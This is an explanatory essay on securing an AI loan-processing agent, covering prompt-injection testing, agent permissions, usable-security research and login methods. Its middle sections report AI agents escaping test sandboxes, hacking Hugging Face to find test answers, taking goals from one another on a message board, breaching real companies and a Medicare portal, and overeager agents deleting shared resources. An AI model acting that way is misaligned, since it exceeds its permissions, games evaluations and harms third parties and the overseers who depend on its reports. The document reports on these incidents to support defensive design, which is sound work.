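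Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, wanted more independent confirmation and preferred to limit what an agent can reach. Later that month, Willison (2026) described a security researcher's claim to have compromised Opus 5 in auto mode 80% of the time, then added a correction saying the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection. An agent can evidently pass a prompt injection test and still be vulnerable to a different kind of attack.

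The lender can apply the same arithmetic to its own tests. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, it would need to test about 300 different doctored documents and have every attack fail. Uploading 30 documents ten times each would support only a claim of under 10%, unless the lender could show that the repeat attempts were independent. It would have to repeat the test whenever its supplier changed the model, preferably with a tester who can see the results and try new attacks.

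## Threats from people and AI agents that already have access

The lender's login page, document filter and application limit won't stop a clerk who looks up a neighbour's loan out of curiosity, a supplier that hackers have broken into, or an AI agent that goes beyond its task, because all three already have access.

According to The Nightly's *Australian news and politics live* (2026), two people face criminal charges over alleged unauthorised access to customer records at Commonwealth Bank, including the Australian prime minister's. One of them had been seconded to the bank from the consultancy Ernst & Young. The allegations are unproven.

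An organisation can't keep its insiders out, so it has to limit what they can do and record what they do. Agents make this harder because they work much faster than people.

### Why an agent might do something dangerous

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, with examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. Most of the examples show overeagerness, where an agent understands the task but does more than the user would allow. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

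An agent can also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent searched a shared cluster of computers and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

Prompt injection is another reason, though Anthropic includes no logged example of it. Anthropic also includes no logged example of an agent pursuing its own goal, which it says it doesn't currently see in practice.

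Anthropic's defence is to block the dangerous action whatever its cause. If the lender's agent tries to send a loan file to a stranger, the lender can block the transfer without knowing why. The cause matters afterwards, because an overeager agent may need narrower permissions, while a prompt injection means someone is attacking the lender.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran without the safeguards that customers' models have, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

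Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew whose agents were responsible, says the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they ran code on dozens of servers and gained administrator-level access to several clusters. They also took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. In updates to an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

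The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they went on attacking Hugging Face because they believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. The program didn't check this, so continuing the attack did not improve their scores.

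This doesn't fit neatly into Anthropic's four reasons. Cheating on a test could count as extreme overeagerness, but agents also took on goals from one another, which resembles prompt injection without an outside attacker.

Hugging Face found the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack, when an alert flagged unusual credential use on OpenAI's systems. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they were already revoked.

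OpenAI had warnings in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant these were. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be an overestimate, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations that reviewed the incident, to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of the May warnings is therefore mostly OpenAI's own.

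OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its strongest models with tools. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run while it strengthened its controls. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. Because the attack had spread over a weekend, Hugging Face also set up alerts that reach someone within minutes on any day.

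Hugging Face's investigators tried to use commercial language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators had to switch to an open-weight model on their own machines.

### The breaches Anthropic found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

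Claude Opus 4.7 obtained one company's credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, including one at a security company, and used that company's credentials to get further in. An unreleased model broke into a third company's application. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic stopped all cyber tests on the day the review began, and said it would expand its monitoring of test runs and check its suppliers more rigorously.

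Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to operational failures than model failures, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal. This is reasonable for most of what happened, since the models generally believed they were in an exercise. But Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and still didn't stop, whereas the unreleased model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

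### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or credentials.

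OpenAI found the breach during a review of old agent runs and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now notifies victims even when its information is incomplete, and monitors models in real time while they train. OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about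 a later hack within 48 hours.

The lender's agent is much less likely to attack anyone. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But the lender's agent can read loan files and send emails, so it could do a lot of harm without breaking into anything.

### Least privilege and temporary credentials

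The lender should start with least privilege. In a report on managing agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) want an agent's permissions to match its current task and change when the task does. An agent that needs more access should have to get explicit authorisation.

When the lender's agent asks an applicant for a missing payslip, it needs access only to that applicant's file and email address, and it doesn't need the power to delete the file. Someone has to work out what access each kind of task requires, and the agent will stall on any task that person didn't foresee. It's quicker to give the agent all the access an officer has, but Bengio and colleagues quote the Chinese cloud provider Huawei Cloud warning customers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

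Credentials should also expire when the task ends. In a post, Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST warn about long-lived access keys, according to a Japanese summary, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. Such keys can end up as readable text in settings files and logs, and anyone who finds one may be able to use it.

Suppose the lender's agent handles 60 applications a day and the lender has 20,000 loan files. A thief who copies a permanent key could read all 20,000. If the agent instead gets a new credential for each application, valid for 15 minutes and one file, a thief who copies a credential could read only that file, and only until the credential expires. But the lender then has to issue 60 credentials a day, which is only practical if a program does it, and the agent has to stop whenever that program breaks down.

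### Giving each agent its own identity

If a loan officer shares a password with an AI agent, the records attribute the agent's actions to the officer. If a loan file is deleted, nobody can tell from the records which of them deleted it. The agent also gets all the officer's permissions, including ones it will never need.

A separate identity solves this only if the system also knows who the agent is working for. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal by the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, for agents to act explicitly on a user's behalf. The agent proves what it is, who authorised it and what it may do. The lender could combine the permissions like this:

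permitted actions = what the officer may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be on every list. For example, if an officer may approve loans but the agent may not, the agent can't approve one even when the officer tells it to. The agent may email applicants, but only those whose files the officer has the right to open.

Controlling agents' access gets harder when one agent hands work to another, because the last agent in the chain shouldn't have more authority than the person who started it. Some systems also create short-lived agents, so giving each one a permanent account isn't feasible.

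NIST is working on these problems. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 responses, and in October 2026 NIST published ten principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, so the lender can't yet buy a product that meets all ten, but it can still stop its officers from sharing their passwords with the agent.

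### Isolation, second approvals and logs

An isolated environment limits the damage when an agent misuses its permissions. Anthropic, whose work on this Bengio and colleagues cite, says the environment has to restrict both the files an agent can change and the network it can reach. If only one is restricted, a compromised agent can use the other to escape.

In October, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published advice for organisations that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies recommend single-use machines and a strict list of permitted network addresses. They also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

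Isolation takes a lot of maintenance. Anthropic notes that staff have to configure each new capability, and that anything needing network access breaks the isolation. OpenAI's test environment had a network exception so that models could install software packages. The lender's agent needs to reach only the loan system, the email server and the language model supplier, so its list of allowed connections would have three entries. A programming agent needs many more connections, and it could use any of them to get around the isolation.

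The lender should require two people, not agents, to approve any action that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting a loan file. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated over an action it recognised as unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. The first agent treated the message as authorisation, although the second had no authority to give it.

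Requiring a second person's approval is practical only for a few actions. If the lender makes five irreversible changes a week and each takes the second person 20 minutes to check, the checks take under two hours. Checking all 300 applications the agent handles in a week would take 100 hours.

The lender also needs logs that the agent can't alter. Each entry can include a hash of the one before, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash in the next. The lender should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system, because someone who controls the whole log could otherwise recalculate every hash.

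It's best if the system that receives an action records it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that an agent's own account of what it did is a claim, not evidence. The writer also criticises the US agencies for omitting identity records, such as which access tokens an agent used, from the monitoring they recommend. After OpenAI's email, the Australian agency checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI said.

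Logs are expensive to search. Kwon's company said it was spending over US$500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents. The lender's logs will be tiny by comparison, but they may contain applicants' payslips, so the lender has to restrict who can read them too.

### When the limits are too tight

People will get round limits that stop them from working. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had, for convenience, set up blanket rules allowing whole classes of commands. Some of those rules let the agent run any code. Auto mode suspends the blanket rules it recognises and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter, though Anthropic admits that its list of dangerous rules is incomplete.

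Suppose a clerk at the lender can open only their own applicants' files, and a colleague is off sick. One of the colleague's applicants phones about a payment due that afternoon, but getting access to the file takes two days. The clerk will probably use the colleague's password, which several people in the office already know. The access rule would then have failed to keep the clerk out, and the log would show that the colleague opened the file.

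A better rule would let the clerk type a reason and immediately get access to the file for one hour. The fraud manager could review these requests the next morning. A dishonest clerk could abuse this access, but the log would correctly show who opened the file.

The lender's access table applies the same approach to everyone. The final column shows what is likely to happen if the limits interfere with ordinary work.

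| Who | May do | May not do | Credential | Second person needed for | Likely workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Open assigned loan files; correct contact details | Change scores or repayment records | Own login; one hour for any other file, with a reason | Deleting a file | Borrows a colleague's password |
| Engineer | Work on loan records with names removed; propose changes to the scoring model | Approve their own changes | Own login; four hours on the live system for each repair | Changing training labels or the live model | Keeps a copy of the live data on a laptop |
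| Language model supplier | Process the document text it receives | Log in to the loan system; keep or pass on documents | No login; supervised screen-sharing for each support request | Moving the lender to a new model version | Asks the lender's staff to email it documents |
| Agent | Read one applicant's file; add notes to it; email the address on file | Run scripts; approve loans; change addresses or logs | Own identity; 15 minutes for each file | Any deletion | An officer lends it a password |

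The lender can look for these workarounds in its logs. If an account is in use on two computers at once, people may be sharing it. A clerk who never requests extra access while covering for an absent colleague may be using the colleague's login. The lender should ask what the clerk was trying to do before disciplining anyone, because the clerk's permissions may have been too narrow. It should also remove permissions that nobody has used for three months.

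## What the claim that unusable security is insecure says

A clerk who borrows a colleague's password defeats an access rule that looked strict on paper. Security specialists often conclude from cases like this that security that people can't use isn't security. The idea is more than a century old, and people have meant quite different things by it.

### From army ciphers to computers

In *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article in a French military journal, Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves. The sixth was that it should be easy to use, without mental strain or a long series of rules to know. He reported that everyone accepted this requirement but disagreed about others. For example, some experts thought a cipher didn't have to be unbreakable, because three or four hours of secrecy was enough for orders in wartime.

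In one of his stories, a cipher failed in both ways at once, because it stopped a minister from reading a dispatch but didn't stop a skilled codebreaker. During a war between Russia and Turkey, the encrypted dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try to decrypt the message without it, and the officer succeeded within a few hours.

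Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave eight principles for designing protection into computers, including least privilege and psychological acceptability. Psychological acceptability means designing the interface so that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". They thought the controls should also match the way users picture what they want to protect, because someone who has to translate "only my team should see this" into a very different language will make mistakes.

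Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design breaks one, its designers should review the design carefully, and they may find that the problem doesn't matter.

### Twelve people and an encryption program

Unlike those two works, Whitten and Tygar's *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999) tested the idea on users. It defines security software as usable if its expected users reliably know which security tasks they need to do, can work out how to do them, don't make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it.

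They tested PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email, because it had a good interface by ordinary standards. PGP gives each user a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it.

The 12 participants were experienced email users, but none could explain this kind of encryption beforehand. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. They had the manuals, and the researchers, posing as the colleagues, answered questions by email.

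Only four participants succeeded. Three emailed the secret without encrypting it, and one of them seemed to think that PGP had encrypted it automatically. Seven participants encrypted messages with only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read them.

Using the wrong key kept the secret from the people who needed it, though it didn't expose the secret. An office where this kept happening would probably go back to ordinary email. BuzzFeed News describes a 2015 test of Mailvelope, a newer program based on PGP, in which nine pairs of participants failed and only one of those nine exchanged public keys. One participant said that in real life they would have given up after five minutes and phoned.

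The PGP study had a small sample of twelve people, all beginners, so it can't show how well staff would do after a month's practice. But the researchers told the participants to encrypt the message, which gave them an advantage over people in an ordinary job, who would have to remember to do it.

### Password users at two companies

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) studied passwords, a control that people already knew how to use. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from employees of one technology company. They then interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction company.

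Half the respondents said they wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may be higher. One employee said he had to write his down because the company made him change it every month. Another user used other people's passwords for certain transactions so that those people would get the blame if anything went wrong.

Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. Staff bypass a rule that interferes with their work, which lowers their respect for the other rules. The security department concludes that the staff are careless and brings in stricter rules, which require even more effort.

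But burden wasn't the only cause. Many users didn't know how attackers guess passwords, or thought nobody would bother to target them. At the construction company, where the threats were easy to see, staff took very good care of their own passwords. The study relied on self-reports and didn't count break-ins, so although it is good evidence that burdensome rules lead to workarounds, it doesn't show how often attackers exploit those workarounds.

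### When it makes sense to ignore advice

Adams and Sasse wanted security departments to explain the threats to users. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, took nearly the opposite view. He argued that users often understand the risks better than the experts do, and that it is rational for them to reject most security advice. His test for a piece of advice is:

cost of the effort < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

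Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Any precaution that takes longer than a second a day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

Herley estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. If all of them spent a minute a day checking web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage.

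Spending a minute checking an address isn't difficult, so Herley's objection applies even to advice that is easy to follow. He questioned whether doing what security required was worth people's while, whereas Whitten and Tygar had asked whether people could do it.

But the $60 million is what phishing cost when people were already taking some precautions. If everyone stopped, phishing would become more profitable and the losses would probably rise.

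His test can also justify a security check. The invented lender loses £72,000 a year to doctored payslips and receives 12,000 documents, a loss of £6 per document. If a loan officer's time costs £24 an hour, a check that prevented the whole loss would be worth up to 15 minutes per document. Opening the payslip and comparing one figure might take a minute. The lender should clearly want officers to do this, but an officer who skips it saves a minute and loses nothing, so a check that is worthwhile for an organisation may not be worthwhile for the person who has to do it.

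### Three versions of the claim

Someone who says that unusable security is insecure might mean any of these:

- Security that people can't use properly is never secure.
- Burdensome security tends to cause errors and workarounds, and these reduce protection.
- Testing whether people can use a control properly is part of testing whether it is secure.

Whitten and Tygar come closest to saying that unusable security is always insecure when they write that security mechanisms "are only effective when used correctly". But their findings, like those of Adams and Sasse, are evidence for a tendency, and Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principle only as a warning.

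### The view that security always costs usability

Many people think instead that each gain in security reduces usability. The best argument for this is that a control applies to people before the system can distinguish attackers from legitimate users. A thief with a stolen password looks just like the clerk who owns it until the system requires more proof of identity, and then the clerk has to provide it too. Limits on what an account can do will also sometimes block a legitimate job that nobody foresaw.

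Plenty of evidence supports this view. FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted, stopped every attack in its tests but completed only about half of the harmless banking tasks. Kerckhoffs saw a similar pattern in 1883, when most ciphers were breakable and the exceptions had equally serious practical drawbacks. He wondered whether a cipher that was both easy to use and secure was as unattainable as the philosopher's stone.

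The monthly password changes seem to be an exception to the trade-off between security and usability, because they made passwords both weaker and more annoying. Someone who believes in this trade-off could reply that the changes were badly designed, and that once designers have removed every step that does no good, any further security will make a system harder to use. That is plausible, but an organisation can't tell which steps do no good until it finds out how people use them.

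The trade-off is also compatible with the claim that burden reduces protection. If each increase in security requires more effort, designers will eventually ask for more effort than people are willing to give. Beyond that point, making a control stricter can reduce the protection it provides.

### A simple model of compliance

A rough way to find that point is to multiply two shares:

protection = share of occasions when people follow the control × share of attacks it then stops

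Suppose the lender can choose between two ways to check applicants' incomes. Officers could phone every applicant's employer. Each call would stop 99% of false incomes, but employers often don't answer, and officers would make the call for only 40% of applications. Or the officer's screen could show the payslip next to the reported income. Comparing them would stop only 80% of false incomes, because some forged payslips look genuine, but officers would do it for 95% of applications.

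| Control | Followed | Attacks stopped when followed | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoning the employer | 40% | 99% | About 40% |
| Comparing on screen | 95% | 80% | 76% |

To match the comparison, officers would have to phone for about 77% of applications (0.76 ÷ 0.99). Making the calls completely reliable would add only 0.4 percentage points of protection. Getting officers to phone for 50% of applications instead of 40% would add almost 10 points.

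But the multiplication works only if attacks are as common when people follow the control as when they don't, and attackers look for times when people skip it. If a fraud ring learns that officers don't phone employers on Friday afternoons, it will apply then, and the calls will stop none of its applications. If half of all attackers know when officers skip the calls, protection falls from about 40% to about 20%. The on-screen comparison has the same weakness, although it leaves fewer gaps for attackers to find.

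Herley gives browser certificate warnings as an example of a control that attackers avoid. A website uses a certificate to prove its identity, and the browser shows a warning if the certificate is faulty. In 2009, phishing sites almost never used certificates, so they almost never set off the warning. As far as Herley could tell, no certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm, and practically all of them were false alarms. He still didn't think browsers could do without certificates. A control that attackers take care to avoid may be limiting what they can do, even if it never catches an attacker.

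The model is also misleading when a single lapse is enough to defeat the protection. Whitten and Tygar point out that if someone leaves a secret unprotected, even briefly, nobody can be sure that an attacker hasn't read it. If 50 clerks share a password and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it safe, compliance in the model would be 95%, but the chance that they all keep it safe is only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰).

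It also doesn't account for controls that do harm. The participant who thought PGP had encrypted his email might have been more careful with the secret if he hadn't had PGP.

### Controls that users can't skip

The claim isn't always true, because some controls work without users' cooperation. Saltzer and Schroeder describe hardware that checks every request a program makes to memory. It allows access only to addresses between two limits, which an ordinary program can't change. Users may find this very inconvenient, but they can't forget it or switch it off. The lender can similarly block its agent from running scripts, whatever its officers would prefer.

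Frustrated users often find another route, as when an engineer keeps a copy of live data on a laptop. A defender of the absolute version might point to this in reply, but an organisation can sometimes close the other routes too.

Another possible reply is that security includes availability, so a system that people can't use is insecure by definition. This supports the absolute version of the claim only for completely unusable systems. The engineer's access rules, like most controls people complain about, are merely annoying.

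### What people do when a browser warns them

An obstacle can also work when people are free to ignore it. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied how people responded to 25,405,944 security warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. The data came from users who had agreed to share statistics with the browsers' makers. Each warning filled the page and discouraged the user from continuing.

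The study covered only warnings that users could bypass. When an attack is certain, the browser shows an error page that users can't bypass, which is another control that works without their cooperation.

| Warning | Clicks needed to bypass it | Share bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | 1 | About a tenth |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | 2 | About a quarter |
| Firefox, certificates | 3 | 33.0% |
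| Chrome, certificates | 1 | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so interrupting people kept most of them away from a dangerous site. Earlier research had led people to expect worse results. In two laboratory studies of similar Firefox certificate warnings, participants bypassed 55% to 80% of the warnings. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they either felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

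The number of clicks doesn't fully explain how often people bypassed the warnings. The certificate warnings fit the idea that more clicks make a warning more effective, but people bypassed Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took an extra click. Repetition may also have mattered. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit, and Akhawe and Felt found signs that people pay less attention to warnings they see often. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice stand out, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

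But heeding a certificate warning doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Many of these warnings appear because a harmless website has a badly configured certificate. If Herley's conclusion still held in 2013, Firefox's certificate warning mostly kept people away from harmless sites, and some of the people who bypassed it may have correctly recognised a false alarm. A control that people skip mainly when it isn't needed protects them better than the compliance model predicts.

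### Easy systems that aren't safe

Systems that demand no effort can be completely insecure. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that many of the most widely used commercial systems of 1975 did nothing to stop a determined user from getting at everything stored on them. This is consistent with the claim that unusable security is insecure, but it contradicts an idea people easily confuse with that claim, that making a system easier to use makes it safer. For example, switching off the lender's document filter would make the system much less annoying to use, but it would also remove the filter's protection.

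### The versions that survive

Unusable security is not always insecure, but burdensome security tends to reduce protection when people can forget, misuse or bypass the control. The size of the effect varies widely. People bypassed about 10% of one browser's warnings and 70% of another's, and a designer couldn't have predicted those figures from the general claim. The best-supported version of the claim is therefore that usability needs testing as part of security, even for controls that a machine enforces, because someone still has to find out whether users are bypassing them.

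Whitten and Tygar explain that if researchers prompt people to do the security task, they can't find out whether those people would have noticed it was necessary. The lender would therefore learn little from asking its officers to find the forgeries in a stack of payslips. It could instead mix 100 doctored payslips into their ordinary work over several months and count how many they miss.

The lender should count Friday afternoons separately. If officers catch 90 of the 100 overall but only two of the ten that arrive on Friday afternoons, a fraud ring that discovers this can apply then and face a 20% chance of being caught instead of 90%.

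## Authentication: choosing logins that people will use correctly

An access rule protects a loan file only if the person using an account is the account's owner. Authentication means checking that someone is who they claim to be. The National Academies committee recommended writing a threat model before choosing a login method. The invented lender already has one, so it can now decide who logs in, how much harm the wrong person could do, what proof to ask for, how people get back in when they lose that proof, and how often to ask again.

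### Who logs in, and what a mistake would cost

Applicants log in perhaps three times, on whatever phone they own, to check on a loan. Officers and clerks log in every day on company laptops and can open many people's files. A few engineers can change the scoring model. The AI agent has its own short-lived credentials.

Letting the wrong person into an applicant's account exposes one person's payslips. The lender estimated that a thief with an officer's login would cost it £300,000, and a thief with an engineer's login could change everybody's scores. Turning the right person away also does harm, because an applicant may borrow elsewhere and a locked-out officer may ask to use a colleague's account.

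NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), part of the US standard SP 800-63-4, covers logins to government systems, but other organisations can use it. A factor is a kind of proof: something the person knows (a password), has (a phone or key) or is (a fingerprint). NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* combines factors into three levels. The last two columns give the recommended limits on how long a login lasts.

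| Level | Proof | Protection against fake sites | Log in again after | Or after idling for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One factor | Not required | 30 days | No limit required |
| 2 | Two factors | Must be available | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| 3 | Two factors, including a key that can't leave its hardware | Required | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

NIST tells US federal agencies to use at least level 2 wherever they make personal information available online, and that level would suit the lender's applicants. It also requires federal staff to use phishing-resistant logins. The lender should require the same of its officers and put its engineers on level 3.

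### What each login stops

The table below compares the main choices. The times come from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, as reported in Shrivastava's *Passkeys see uptake, but slow adoption keeps passwords in use for now*. FIDO gives one figure for all the older methods. The success rates for passwords and phone approvals come from *User-to-PC Authentication Through Confirmation on Mobile Devices* (2025), which tested people logging in to a PC.

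| Login | Stops | Doesn't stop | Time and success | If the user loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Guessing, if the password is long and the system limits attempts | Fake sites; reuse of a password stolen elsewhere | 97% success | Reset |
| Password and one-time code | A thief who has only the password | Fake sites that pass on the code | 31.2 seconds and 63% success for older methods together | Printed spare codes |
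| Password and push approval | A thief who has only the password | Fake sites; repeated requests | 98% success for approval on a phone or watch, without a password | Second device |
| Passkey | Guessing, reuse and fake sites | Malicious software on the device; weak recovery | 8.5 seconds, 93% success | Another synced device, or a spare key |
| Hardware key | The same, and theft of a synced copy | Malicious software on the computer; weak recovery | No separate figures | Second key |

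One-time codes fail against fake sites because a code works for whoever enters it first. If an officer types a password and code into a copy of the lender's login page, the attacker's software can enter both on the real page seconds later. For this reason, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* doesn't classify manually entered codes as phishing-resistant. It also bars emailed codes as a second factor and restricts codes sent by text message or phone call.

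### How a passkey resists a fake site

A passkey is a pair of linked keys that a person's device creates for one website. The website keeps the public key, which is no use to a thief. The private key stays on the device or in the owner's password manager. Logging in takes five steps:

1. The website sends the browser a new random number.
2. The browser passes the number to the device, along with the domain name of the site it has actually opened.
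3. The owner unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. The device signs the number with the private key it holds for that domain.
5. The website checks the signature with the public key.

If an officer opens a perfect copy of the lender's login page at a domain that differs by one letter, the device has no passkey to sign with for that domain. Forwarding the real site's random number doesn't help the attacker, because the device still uses the domain open in the browser. A caller can't talk the officer into reading out the private key either, because the officer has never seen it.

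NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". In the earlier compliance model, this amounts to nearly everyone following the control, because users have no step to skip.

But the protection is much weaker if the real site also accepts a password. An attacker can say on the fake page that passkeys are out of order and ask for the password instead. A passkey also can't protect an officer whose laptop an attacker already controls, because the attacker can wait for the officer to log in and then use the open session.

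Syncing a passkey through a password manager makes it easier to replace a lost phone, but the owner then depends on a company such as Apple or Google. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) notes that this can conflict with an employer's security policy. NIST doesn't allow synced passkeys at level 3, because software can copy the private key. The lender's officers could use synced passkeys, but its engineers would need hardware keys.

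### When a phone keeps asking

In the simplest kind of push approval, the user's phone shows a login request and the user taps "approve". An attacker who has the password can send as many requests as the system allows. If a user has a 2% chance of approving each request, by mistake or to make the requests stop, the chance of at least one approval in 50 requests is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

In September 2022, an attacker got into Uber's systems through a contractor's account. According to Uber, the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password and tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login, and the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached other employees' accounts and several internal tools.

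NIST now rules out approval by a tap alone because of these "authentication fatigue" attacks. The user must transfer a code between devices, for instance by typing a number from the login screen into the phone. Someone who isn't trying to log in has no number to type. Choosing the number from a short list isn't enough, since a user who wants the requests to stop could guess it. NIST also recommends limiting how many requests a system sends. These measures address fatigue attacks but don't stop phishing, because an attacker can still phone the user, pretend to be from the IT department and read out the number.

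### Why NIST dropped password changes

Regular password changes are supposed to lock out anyone who has stolen the old password. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*. Their university made users change passwords every three months. The researchers obtained scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts and recovered enough of the originals to study 7,752 of those accounts.

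Researchers wrote a program that takes an old password and tries small changes to it, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". They trained it on some accounts to learn which changes to try first, then tested it on others. With unlimited guesses, the program found a later password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. With a smaller set of changes, it found one for 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average, few enough for an attacker to try on an ordinary login page.

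Stronger passwords didn't reliably help. The program broke 54% of accounts in the weakest fifth and 22% in the next fifth, but at least 40% in each of the three strongest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard to invent one good password may be reluctant to invent another, though they didn't test this.

The study covers one university, and it left out accounts where the researchers couldn't recover any usable password, so it probably overstates how predictable people are. Expiry also kept this program out of the majority of accounts. But it does nothing about a thief who acts on the first day, and every honest user pays for it four times a year. That seems a poor bargain, and NIST now forbids it. Its rules for passwords are:

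- At least 15 characters if the password is the only factor, or eight if there is a second one. Systems should accept at least 64.
- No rules about mixing letters, digits and symbols.
- No periodic changes, but a forced change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.
- A check of each new password against a list of common and leaked ones.
- No security questions such as the name of a first pet, and no blocking of password managers.

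NIST also limits consecutive failed attempts to 100, which gives someone guessing a six-digit code about a one in 10,000 chance of getting in.

### Passkeys in use

The UK government, which does not sell passkeys, tested them on its login service, which has over 23 million users. Biometric Update's *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* reports that more than 300,000 people switched to passkeys in the trial. They are about 1.3% of users but account for nearly one in ten daily logins, so they must log in far more often than most users, and may be more comfortable with technology. The government says a passkey login can be up to eight times faster than a password and code. Passwords remain available as a fallback, so these users don't get full protection from fake sites.

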